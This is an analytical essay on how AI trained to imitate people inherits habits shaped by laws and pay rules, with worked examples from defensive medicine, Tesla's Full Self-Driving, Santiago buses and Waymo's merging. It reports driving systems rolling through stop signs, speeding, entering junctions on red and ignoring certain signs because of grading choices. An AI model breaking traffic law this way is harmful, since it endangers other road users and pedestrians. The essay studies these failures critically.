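# How AI trained on human behaviour picks up habits produced by local laws and payment rules

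## How a model that copies people can copy their incentives

Many AI systems learn a task from records of people doing it, such as how drivers drove, what doctors ordered or what writers wrote. Laws, liability rules and pay schemes shape some of what those people do. A model that copies people closely can pick up the resulting habits along with the skill, and keep those habits in places where the incentives are weaker, absent or reversed.

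The rules of the road require a driver joining a crowded motorway to wait for a gap, but nobody leaves one. Waiting could delay her by ten minutes, and the police almost never fine anyone for pushing in, so she edges into the lane until somebody brakes. In a city where cameras catch drivers who do this, she would probably wait.

An emergency doctor who thinks a patient's mild chest pain is very unlikely to be heart trouble may order a scan anyway, for fear of a lawsuit. The fear has some basis. According to *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*, missed acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) is among the most common malpractice claims against American emergency doctors, and it has the highest average payout of any emergency complaint, $2.3 million. Ordering tests for this reason is usually called defensive medicine,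 a term that *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* also applies to refusing to perform risky procedures.

The driver and the doctor are *demonstrators*, people whose recorded actions, decisions or writing developers train a model to reproduce. Their *incentive regime* is the set of laws, enforcement, liability rules and pay schemes that determine what they personally gain or lose by their choices in a particular place and period. Their behaviour is *incentive-driven* if it would change under a different regime, with the task and their skill unchanged.

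### Learning by copying

Imitation learning trains a model to act as demonstrators acted. The other common way to train a model to act is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for what it does. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trial and error that reinforces the actions that work and gradually suppresses the rest. An imitation learner gets no reward, only the demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) observes that it is often simple to show the behaviour one wants but hard to write down a reward that would produce it. Imitation learning is popular for this reason.

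The simplest version is behaviour cloning. Developers split the recordings into pairs of a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it, then train a model to predict the action from the situation. This is supervised learning, which is also used to train models to label photographs. The trained model then does what it predicts the demonstrator would have done.

Behaviour cloning can copy any demonstrator, good or bad. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents the method as assuming that the expert acts optimally, but we need that assumption only to call the result good. Foster and colleagues let the expert follow any policy, and their mathematics bounds only the gap between the clone's performance and the expert's. The bound tightens as demonstrations accumulate, so a sufficiently flexible model with plenty of data ends up acting much like its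 demonstrators, including ordering defensive scans.

Researchers already train models to copy doctors' decisions. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) fitted decision trees to clinicians' treatment choices in rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, then built policies from the treatments clinicians chose most often for patients in a similar state. By their estimates, these policies did better on average than current practice. That is plausible, since using the most common choice filters out individual doctors' quirks and mistakes. But it would still keep doctors' responses to a liability rule, because such a rule pushes every doctor in the data the same way.

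Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same kind of recordings but infers goals that would explain the behaviour, written as a reward function. Developers can then train a model to pursue those goals in a new setting. This looks like the better method when a model moves to another country, because the goal of making patients well still applies there even though the habit of scanning them may not. However, many reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour, which is why *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the problem as ill-defined in general.

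A large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text, is also an imitator. In Foster and colleagues' account, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. Standard pretraining makes the recorded next token as probable as possible, so it is a form of behaviour cloning. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise describes both pretraining and the supervised fine-tuning that follows it as predominantly imitation.

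After a chatbot has learned to imitate text, developers shape its conduct with examples, ratings and rewards, a stage called post-training. They reward answers that users prefer, but Weisenthal (2025) points out in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* that they also limit how far the model moves from the original imitator. Weisenthal's running example is statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. If the training text consists mostly of online discussions of their side effects, the model's answers will probably dwell on side effects. Weisenthal also warns against training on doctors' notes alone, because a model that imitates the notes gets no information about how the patients fared.

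### Value for the task and private cost

A little notation makes the problem exact. In situation *s*, a demonstrator under regime *r* picks the action *a* that maximises

U(s,a) − C_r(s,a)

Here U is the value of the action for the task, such as the patient's health. C_r is the private cost that law or pay attaches to the action in regime *r*, and it is negative where the regime rewards the action. Cloning reproduces the choices that result from subtracting C_r from U, but the recordings don't show the two terms separately.

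The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. A doctor must decide whether to test a patient who has a disease with probability *p*. A needed test brings a benefit B, and a needless one does harm H. Testing is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

p > H/(H + B)

Pauker and Kassirer set out this threshold rule for treatment decisions in 1980. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) states it in the same form, and *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* extends the framework to tests.

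Real doctors seem to follow something like this rule. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, six written cases of lung clots and leukaemia. More participants chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm rose. The survey was small, used written cases rather than real patients, and told participants at what probability treatment was justified, so it supports the direction of the rule more than its precision.

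Suppose the harm of testing a healthy patient is H = 1 and the benefit of testing a sick one is B = 19. The doctor then tests anyone whose chance of disease, p, is above 1/20, or 5%. If a law makes each missed case cost the doctor L = 30, the doctor weighs p × (B + L) against (1 − p) × H, and the threshold falls to 1/50, or 2%.

A clone of this doctor tests anyone with at least a 2% chance of disease, and it keeps that threshold if a hospital installs it in a country where L = 0. If 1,000 patients there each have a 3% chance of disease, the clone tests them all. This helps the 30 who are ill, for a gain of 30 × 19 = 570, and harms the 970 who are not, for a loss of 970. The patients are 400 units worse off overall, and the extra testing gives nobody legal protection because there was no legal risk.

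The opposite error is also possible. *The impact of EMTALA on medical malpractice framework models* describes a model by Michael Frakes in which a doctor can be sued for treating badly as well as for failing to treat. A penalty for harm done during testing adds to H and raises the threshold for testing, so a clone of doctors from a country with such a penalty would test too little abroad.

Pooling records from several countries does not solve this. Suppose that 70% of the records come from a country with L = 30 and the rest from one with L = 0, with similar patients in both. At a 3% chance of disease, every doctor in the first country tests and no doctor in the second does. A clone with no information about location will predict a test with probability 0.7, although no doctor in either country tests at that rate. If the records state the country, the clone can learn both thresholds and apply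 each where it belongs, but it has no data on the threshold in a country missing from the records.

### What the choices reveal

An analyst could not recover B from the records. With H fixed at 1, a threshold of 2% implies that B + L = 49, but not how much of that total is B. Pay makes B even harder to recover. If the doctor earns a fee F for every test, whatever the result, the threshold without liability becomes (H − F)/(H + B), and a fee of 0.6 lowers the threshold as much as the lawsuit does.

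| Benefit of a needed test (B) | Liability for a missed case (L) | Fee per test (F) | Doctor's threshold | Threshold best for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 30 | 0 | 2% | 5% |
| 49 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 19 | 0 | 0.6 | 2% | 5% |

A doctor with B = 49 and no liability is practising good medicine with a very useful test. Yet all three rows produce identical records, and a million more records would only make the estimate of the 2% more precise. This is a failure of *identifiability*, which means that even unlimited data of this kind cannot single out one explanation of the behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) makes the general point that the true reward function is "fundamentally unidentifiable" in a single fixed environment.

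Comparing two regimes shows only how much L differs between them. Suppose that across the border equally skilled doctors with similar patients test at 2.5%. There B + L = 39, so the liability cost must be 10 units lower than at home. L could be 20 there and 30 at home, with B = 19, or 0 there and 10 at home, with B = 39. To find B, the analyst needs a regime where L is known from another source. The easiest case is a country where doctors cannot be sued, so L is 0. If they test at 5% there, B is 19. This inference still assumes that H and B are the same in both countries and that doctors in both judge probabilities equally well.

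Developers can avoid this problem by training a model on *outcome labels*, which record whether the patient turned out to have the disease, instead of *decision labels*, which record what the doctor did. The model can then estimate *p*, and whoever deploys it can set the threshold to suit the place where it is used.

One could skip all this and state in an LLM's prompt how much each kind of error matters locally, but an LLM can hold the right information about risk and still set its threshold badly. Liu and colleagues gave four open-weight LLMs descriptions of 768 patients from a diabetes dataset and stated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse, using eleven ratios and three phrasings. The models' internal states encoded patients' risk about as well as conventional statistical classifiers. But the outputs both moved in the right directions and kept the right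 order, as one error was described as increasingly worse than the other, in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. The models came from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are old and weak by current standards, so the result is a poor guide to today's best systems.

### The Lucas critique and the inversion problem

Economists met a version of this problem half a century ago, when governments were comparing policies using equations fitted to past data. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that the equations summarise the decisions of people who were doing the best they could under the policies of the time. When the policy changes, the best decisions change, and the old equations no longer hold. For instance, a temporary income tax surcharge leads people to spend a larger share of their remaining income, which makes a forecast based on their usual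 habits inaccurate.

This objection, now known as the Lucas critique, applies even to models that forecast well. Lucas granted that the models of his day did so in the short term, but he denied that their success was evidence about what would happen under a new policy. Similarly, the clone in the example will match the doctors almost perfectly when tested on new records from the country where it learned, but that score is no evidence of how well it will serve patients where L = 0.

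Lucas, though, was concerned with forecasts of people, who would adapt to a new rule. A clone replaces those people, so the adaptation never happens.

Lucas also suggested treating the parameters of people's behaviour as a function of the policy and estimating that function. In the testing example, the function is 1/(20 + L). An analyst who knew the threshold and L for several countries could fit the curve and find that the threshold is 5% when L is zero. Lucas had some hope for this approach where the rules are stable and people understand them, but little where policy changes without announcement.

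Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, approach the gap from psychology. They argue that much machine learning predicts behaviour, while its makers hope to learn about a mental state, such as what people want or what an expert really thinks. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for one brand of crisps and used to limit it by buying small bags. The pantry predicts accurately what the owner will eat, but it orders larger and larger bags, which leaves the owner worse off.

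Kleinberg and colleagues call working back from behaviour to the mental state an inversion problem. They compare it to sonar, where turning echo times into distances requires the physics of sound in water. More behavioural data improves the prediction, but inferring the mental state also requires a theory of how it produced the behaviour. In the testing example, U − C_r is a crude theory of this kind. The researchers also recommend asking a small sample of people directly and using the answers to interpret the larger dataset. For example, one could ask a few hundred doctors which tests they would order if nobody could sue them, though the doctors may not know.

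### Incentives, mistakes, prejudice and convention

Most of the distortions that Kleinberg and colleagues discuss have little to do with law or pay. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. Baseball umpires call strikes in a roughly oval zone, although the rulebook defines a rectangular one. Clinicians are more likely to overlook physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. A model trained to copy these people would learn these distortions as readily as it learns defensive testing.

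A behaviour is incentive-driven if it would change when the laws or payment rules changed and everything else stayed the same. A tired radiologist who misses a fracture would still miss it if malpractice suits were abolished, so the error is a lapse of skill. A clinician who takes some patients' pain less seriously out of prejudice would probably do so under any fee schedule. Some habits, like the order in which a doctor fills in the headings of a note, are harmless conventions that a model may as well copy.

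In practice, it can be hard to separate habits caused by incentives from habits with other causes. Tiredness depends on the length of shifts, which pay schemes affect. A doctor who trained in a litigious city may order scans out of habit, sincerely believe that this is good medicine, and carry on for years after a reform, because the old incentive shaped how her teachers practised. Doctors can also dread missing a case without any threat of a lawsuit. Djulbegovic and colleagues found that a model that included intuition and anticipated regret explained their participants' choices better than one that only weighed benefit and harm. Driving on the right is a convention, but it counts as incentive-driven because the law enforces it and drivers would switch if the law changed. Nobody wants to remove this habit from a self-driving car, which only has to change sides when it enters a country that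 drives on the left.

C_r can improve behaviour as well as distort it. A speeding fine makes a driver take some account of a danger to other people that she might otherwise ignore. If U covers only her own journey, the fine brings her driving closer to what everyone else would want, and a model that had somehow learned U alone would drive worse than the people it learned from.

### Three claims

To say that a model inherited a habit from an incentive is to make three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

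One claim is that the incentive changes how people behave. Evidence for it has to come from comparing similar demonstrators doing the same task under different rules, or the same demonstrators before and after a reform. Such evidence can be harder to find than the stories suggest. Even for chest pain, where malpractice payouts are large, *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* notes that a clear link between the liability climate and defensive practice has been difficult to establish.

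Another claim is that the model shows the trait. Checking this requires measuring the model in situations where the trait would change the decision. For the testing clone, these are patients whose chance of disease is between 2% and 5%, because defensive and non-defensive doctors make the same decisions for all other patients.

The last claim, that the model got the trait from those people, is the hardest to establish because the same trait can have other sources. Engineers may have written it in as a rule, or post-training may have rewarded it. It may also be an imitation error. Foster and colleagues describe how small early deviations can carry a clone into situations where it imitates less accurately, and what it does there may have nothing to do with anyone's incentives. The most direct test would be to train two models that differ only in the legal or payment rules their demonstrators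 worked under. If a clone of doctors who face no liability also tests at 2%, lawsuits don't explain the trait.

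## Rolling stops and speeding in Tesla's American driving system

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes. The owner must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, and remains legally responsible for how the car drives. At various times the system has rolled through stop signs and exceeded speed limits, as American drivers often do. The best-known episode, a recall in 2022, involved rolling stops that Tesla's engineers had written into the software, so the system had not learned them from human drivers. That explanation became plausible only later, once Tesla started training the system to copy human driving.

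### Why American drivers roll and speed

A driver who slows to walking pace at an empty junction instead of stopping saves a few seconds and very rarely meets a police officer. Mild speeding also carries little risk of punishment. DeAngelo and Hansen observe in *Life and Death in the Fast Lane* (2008) that police almost always allow a "cushion" above the limit before they write tickets. In Oregon, where the freeway limit was 65 mph in 2003, a state trooper told HeraldNet that officers ignored anyone driving below 80 (*Oregon troopers overwhelmed*).

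The effect of enforcement is hard to measure because places with more offending tend to hire more police. The economists DeAngelo and Hansen avoided this problem by studying police layoffs caused by a budget crisis in Oregon. In January 2003 the state's voters rejected an income tax increase, and on 1 February the state police laid off 117 of their 354 roadway troopers. Seniority alone decided who was laid off, so the cut had nothing to do with how people were driving. DeAngelo and Hansen compared crashes on dry highways for roughly three years on either side of the layoffs.

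| Monthly average | Before the layoffs | After the layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Citations by state police | 7,369 | 5,450 |
| Deaths | 11.9 | 14.2 |
| Incapacitating injuries | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| Visible injuries | 164.2 | 183.7 |

DeAngelo and Hansen's estimates link the layoffs to an 11% rise in injuries and a 17% rise in deaths on highways and freeways, although the distance people drove barely changed. The effects were similar when they used control groups in the version published in 2014. They inferred the speeding from the crashes rather than measuring it. The rise was largest in summer, when traffic moves faster, which is consistent with that inference. Their study covers only highways, so the link between enforcement and rolling through stop signs is an inference from the same reasoning.

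The same data give a sense of how small the expected fine is. Oregonians drove about 20.5 billion miles a year on these roads, which works out at one state police citation for every 230,000 miles before the layoffs and one for every 315,000 after. Someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would have received a ticket about once every 19 years before the layoffs and once every 26 years after. If a ticket cost $200 (an invented figure), the expected fine before the layoffs was less than a tenth of a cent per mile. Habitual speeders are more likely to be ticketed than this average suggests, which may be why losing a third of the troopers could still make a difference.

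### The rolling stop that engineers wrote

Tesla described its rolling stop feature in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. Tesla released the feature in a software update on 20 October 2020. It let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph.

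The car rolled through a stop sign only if seven conditions held, and otherwise stopped completely. The owner had to have enabled the feature in the settings menu, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

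The rolling stop was a programmed feature. The form describes it as "designed" to work this way, and it had a menu switch and a list of preconditions, which a habit learned from drivers' behaviour would not have. Engineers knew the local custom, judged it acceptable in certain circumstances and wrote it as a rule. Incentives may well have shaped the custom, but it reached the car through the engineers' decision, not through training data.

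Tesla could remove the rolling-stop feature easily because it was a rule. The company met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, decided on a recall of 53,822 cars on 20 January, and planned to switch the feature off by a wireless update in early February. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, objected that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022), and Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. The lack of known crashes is weak evidence of safety, because serious crashes at quiet 30 mph junctions are rare anyway. Fifteen months without one in a limited test fleet would be unsurprising even if the feature raised the risk somewhat.

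In February 2023, after deleting the rule, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars. According to NHTSA documents quoted by Fortune (2023), the software could fail to stop completely at stop signs and could exceed speed limits. It might also respond inadequately when posted limits changed or when the driver adjusted the speed. These last two are faults in handling signs and settings, and can be explained without any human habit.

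### Training on human driving

Until then, hand-written code made most driving decisions. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk*, in a passage reproduced by Greenspun (2023), describes a system that identified lane markings, signals and other vehicles, then applied rules such as stopping at red lights. Shroff, a Tesla engineer, told Isaacson that the replacement was a neural network that learns the car's path from millions of examples of what people have done. Musk's team found that the network worked poorly until it had at least a million video clips and worked very well after one and a half million.

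In August 2023 Musk broadcast a drive in a car running version 12 of FSD. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Musk said the earlier version had over 300,000 lines of C++ and this one had basically none, with no line for stopping at a stop sign. This approach is behaviour cloning, and engineers call it *end-to-end* because one network handles everything from the camera images to the controls.

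At one junction on that drive, the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was in the car, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, according to data Tesla had analysed. Musk added that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

The 0.5% could mean either that almost no stops are complete or that almost no drivers stop completely every time. *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Notebookcheck's account of the same drive, reports that Musk first said 5% and Elluswamy corrected him, saying that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs. If so, most of the stops in Tesla's data could still be complete, because a driver who stops fully at nine signs out of ten has only about a 0.5% chance of doing so at 50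 signs in a row (0.9^50). Musk's remark about having to train for full stops suggests that rolling was common in the clips, but doesn't show how common.

Even so, this is the best evidence that Tesla's system inherited a habit. A car with no code for stop signs did what many of the drivers it learned from do, and its developers said they had to work against the data to prevent it. But the evidence consists of one junction on one livestream, and the network could also have rolled through because it averaged different drivers' speeds. Suppose half the drivers in the data stop completely and the other half roll through at 6 mph. A network that can predict only one speed, and is trained to minimise its average squared error, will predict 3 mph. It will then roll through every time, although only half the drivers did. To separate these explanations, researchers could train the same network with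 and without the rolling clips and compare its rate of full stops with the drivers' rate in each set.

Elluswamy has since presented learning from people as an advantage. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his view that the system can learn subtle value judgments from real driving. Briefly's summary of that article gives two of his examples, deciding whether to drive around a puddle and whether to enter an empty oncoming lane for a moment. He concludes that robots trained on human data learn what humans value. Human driving does reflect what people value, but it also reflects what the police tolerate, and video of a rolling stop isn't enough to tell the two apart.

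### The federal investigation into traffic violations

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation called *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars. It began with 58 reported incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In most reports, the car entered a junction against a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. Six of the red-light cases ended in crashes with other vehicles, and some cars appeared to stop completely before driving on. Several incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem.

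These don't look like habits that American drivers acquired from lax enforcement. People do run red lights, but they seldom stop at one, wait, and then pull out into crossing traffic, and hardly anyone turns into oncoming cars to save time. The system probably misjudged the signal or the road layout, or applied behaviour from one kind of junction to another. A car that stops at a red light and then proceeds, for example, is driving as it should at a stop sign. If so, the behaviour may come from imitation in a loose sense, but no law or fine explains it.

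In December 2025 the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, and it had added railway crossings to the inquiry. It asked for a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including what the car detected, what it planned to do and what messages it gave the driver. In its eleven requests, the agency did not specifically ask which human drivers the network learned from or how Tesla chose them. The investigation could therefore show that the system breaks the law, and how often, without showing whether it learned to do so from human drivers.

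Tesla's answer was due on 19 January 2026, but the company obtained five more weeks to review over 8,000 potential violations (Jain, 2026, *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe*). In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the agency and the company had held a series of meetings on the violations. In early September, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of the process, and had produced no recall, according to the Chinese news report *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). A separate inquiry into how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust has moved to a more advanced stage, and news coverage sometimes confuses the two.

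On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which concerns about 1,000 Tesla Robotaxis, cars that carry passengers without a human driver. The evidence so far is thin, covering four incidents, three of them shown in social media videos, and no crashes. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, gives the deadline for deciding whether to investigate as around 21 January 2027, and notes that videos from the service's launch in Austin in June 2025 had already shown cars exceeding the limit. If the allegation is true, the cause can't be an owner at the wheel setting too high a speed. Possible causes would include the training data, Tesla's own settings and a failure to recognise the school zone.

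A crash at a stop sign, even a fatal one, may not show whether a driving system learned rolling stops from human drivers. In July 2025 a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and killed the 82-year-old driver of another car. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on. But the public record doesn't show whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. The car may also have failed to notice the sign, in which case it was not imitating a rolling stop.

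### Choosing which drivers to copy

An obvious way to keep a network from copying bad driving is to train it on better drivers, and Tesla did select its clips. Isaacson asked whether a network trained on customers would drive only as well as the average person, and Shroff answered that the company used data only from situations that people had handled well. Labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

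A clone trained on selected clips reproduces each action in proportion to how often drivers took it multiplied by how often graders kept it. Suppose that of 1,000 clips of cars approaching stop signs, 50 show full stops and 950 show rolling ones (again, invented figures). If graders keep 90% of the full stops and 10% of the rolling ones, 45 and 95 clips remain, so the clone still rolls about two times in three. For it to stop fully 95% of the time, the graders could keep only about one rolling stop in 400. When rolling stops are this common, a general preference for good driving won't filter out enough of them. Graders need an explicit rule to reject any clip with a rolling stop, however smooth the rest of the drive.

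Strict selection also changes which situations the network is trained on. Drivers who usually roll will stop fully when a lorry is crossing or a police car is waiting at the corner. If the selected stops come mostly from busy junctions, the network may learn to stop for the lorry and still roll when the junction is empty. Tesla had almost two million cars collecting video when Isaacson was writing, so it could search for the rare full stop at an empty junction. A company with a small fleet might have to stage such stops with its own drivers.

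Whoever writes the grading instructions then decides what counts as good driving. Uber drivers get five stars by pleasing passengers, who want a smooth and reasonably quick journey. Few passengers would take off a star for a gentle roll through an empty junction, but some might for a jerky full stop. Because ratings affect a driver's income, using a five-star Uber driver as the standard replaces the weak incentives of traffic enforcement with those of a taxi app.

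Tesla has also reportedly told labellers to disregard signs that forbid turning on red or making a U-turn. If that is accurate, the selection of training examples worked against the law in those cases, and Tesla would be at least partly responsible if a car ignored such a sign. Engineers also decided which laws the car could bend when they introduced the rolling stop in 2020, but they had to write that decision down as a rule, which Tesla could later explain to the regulator in detail. Decisions made through grading are much harder for an outsider to find. They also don't carry over to countries with different traffic laws, which matters now that Tesla has sought exemptions from European rules.

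### Is it safer to match the traffic?

One could object that a car should copy the speeding, because differences in speed cause collisions. If everyone else is doing 75 in a 65 zone, a car at 65 forces other drivers to brake and overtake. Training on clips of drivers who obey the limit would then teach the car to drive dangerously.

The evidence on speed and deaths makes this more worrying than it sounds. In 1987 the American government allowed states to raise the limit on rural interstate motorways from 55 to 65 mph. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimate that the higher limit raised average speeds by about 2 mph, or 3.5%, while the fatality rate rose by roughly 35%. That is a surprisingly large effect for such a small change, and the average may hide bigger changes among the fastest drivers. But the estimate is consistent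 with the deaths in Oregon.

Both studies are about what happens when traffic as a whole speeds up. They don't show that a single car is safer at 65 when the cars around it are doing 75, and the objection may well be right about that car. The objection gets weaker as more cars use FSD, because they become part of the traffic that other drivers match. FSD had 1.48 million paying users by the middle of 2026, according to the Chinese report. If all their cars adopt the prevailing speed, they help to keep it where it is.

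The objection also covers only some of the conduct. It hardly applies in a school zone, where the low limit protects children on foot. It could not have justified the rolling stop of 2020 either, which the software performed only when it detected no relevant moving cars nearby.

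## Merging and Waymo's move to assertive driving

Merging is probably the best argument for letting a driving system share the habits of the drivers around it. In dense traffic, a car that waits for somebody to leave it a gap may not get where it is going, whereas a car that keeps to the speed limit still will. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had this problem in San Francisco. Its cars were known for being polite and sometimes got stuck, and by 2025 the company was making them more assertive. Waymo describes the change as deliberate, and no public evidence shows that the cars learned to be assertive from ordinary drivers.

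### The merge as a game

Suppose two drivers reach the same gap, and each must go or yield without knowing what the other will do. The table shows invented payoffs for one driver, and the other driver's payoffs are the same.

| | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes | −100 (crash) | 2 |
| Driver yields | 0 | −1 (both wait) |

Let *q* be the probability that the other driver goes. Going is then worth 2(1 − q) − 100q on average, and yielding is worth −(1 − q). The two are equal when

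3(1 − q) = 100q, which gives q = 3/103

or about 3%. If other drivers push in less often than this, pushing in pays, and more people will try it. If they push in more often, the risk of a crash makes yielding the better choice. Traffic should therefore settle at about 3%, where a driver has no reason to prefer either action.

Now suppose that insurance or weak liability cuts a driver's own cost of a crash from 100 to 20. The same calculation gives q = 3/23, or about 13%. The rule change alone raises the level of aggression, without any driver becoming bolder or more selfish. A crash happens when both drivers go, with probability q², so crashes rise much faster than pushing in does.

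| | Crash costs the driver 100 | Crash costs the driver 20 |
|---|---|---|
| How often each driver pushes in | 2.9% | 13% |
| Encounters that end in a crash | 1 in 1,179 | 1 in 59 |
| Average payoff to each driver | −0.97 | −0.87 |
| Average payoff with each crash still counted at 100 | −0.97 | −2.23 |

The drivers end up slightly better off, but the other 80 units of each crash's cost have shifted to somebody else, such as an insurer or an injured person who can no longer sue. If we include those units, the average encounter costs more than twice what it did before.

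The game is a better guide to traffic as a whole than to any one driver. At the balance point, each driver pushes in at whatever rate leaves the *other* driver indifferent. So if only one of the two had a crash cost of 20, the other would push in more in the game, which is hard to believe of real people. The game is more sensibly applied to a law or pay scheme that covers everyone on the road.

### Bus pay in Santiago

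Until 2007, some bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, earned a fixed wage, but most earned a share of each fare, so the driver who reached a stop first collected the fares there. *The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Munoz, 2015) compared the two groups on similar routes. Passengers waited 13% less for buses whose drivers were paid per passenger, but those drivers had 67% more accidents per kilometre. Salmon's *Report Report Report 1* quotes the underlying rates from an earlier version of the study: 10.03 accidents per million kilometres for drivers paid per passenger and 5.98 for those on a fixed wage. The researchers estimated that bringing every bus in the city to the lower rate would save 55 lives a year.

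The shorter waits and the accidents both come from drivers competing for passengers. A driver paid per passenger who runs just behind another bus has a reason to hang back or overtake, because the stops are empty. Drivers even bought information from *sapos*, who stood at bus stops and noted when each bus had passed. When Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz (2005) surveyed drivers on the per-passenger scheme, 63% said they "always" tried to pass the bus in front when two were travelling together.

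In the game, this kind of pay raises the prize for going first but doesn't change the loss from a crash. If we treat the accidents as failed merges, which is a big simplification, raising the prize from 2 to about 2.9 is enough to produce 67% more of them.

The comparison is imperfect. According to *How do driver compensation schemes affect bus system performance?*, an earlier report on the same two schemes, only two companies paid fixed wages, and they ran routes feeding metro stations under recently awarded concessions. They may have trained or supervised their drivers differently. Drivers who enjoy racing may also have chosen the jobs that rewarded it, so character may explain some of the gap. But the per-passenger companies were less likely to report minor accidents, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. The city's plan for overhauling its buses put every driver on a fixed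 wage, partly because of this research.

A model trained to imitate the drivers paid per passenger would learn to keep buses well spaced, which is useful anywhere. It would also learn to race other buses, and to drive past someone waiting alone, as these drivers sometimes did because one fare wasn't worth the stop.

### No-fault insurance and road deaths

Evidence on the cost of crashes comes from American insurance law. Under a no-fault system, a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's losses whoever caused the accident, and the law limits lawsuits between drivers. Sixteen states had adopted such a system by 1975. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) use data from all the states between 1970 and 1998 to estimate that the limits on liability raised road deaths by about 6%.

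Earlier studies disagreed about whether no-fault laws raised deaths, lowered them or made no clear difference. One likely reason is that most states made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, and insurance can make drivers less careful. Cohen and Dehejia separated the two effects by comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. They also found that a one-point fall in the percentage of uninsured drivers led to about 2% more deaths. *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, similarly found that deaths were higher where states required more insurance cover.

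An effect of 6% is much smaller than the game's twentyfold rise in crashes. Lowering the game's crash cost from 100 to 97 would be enough to produce it. A reduction that small seems about right for real drivers, because insurance can pay for a car and a hospital bill but can't undo a broken neck. Cutting the crash cost to 20 shows the direction of the effect but greatly exaggerates its size.

### How Waymo changed its cars

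*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that a Waymo used to let the other car go first when both reached a stop sign at the same time, and that one regular passenger sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. In an online discussion of a San Francisco Chronicle article, *Waymos are getting more assertive*, another passenger described a Waymo that needed to cross three lanes of bumper-to-bumper traffic. It signalled briefly, then drove round the block instead.

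In the game, drivers who know that a car always yields do best by going every time. Yielding to a driver who goes has a payoff of 0, so the car loses nothing in any single encounter, but a new driver arrives every few seconds and the car never merges.

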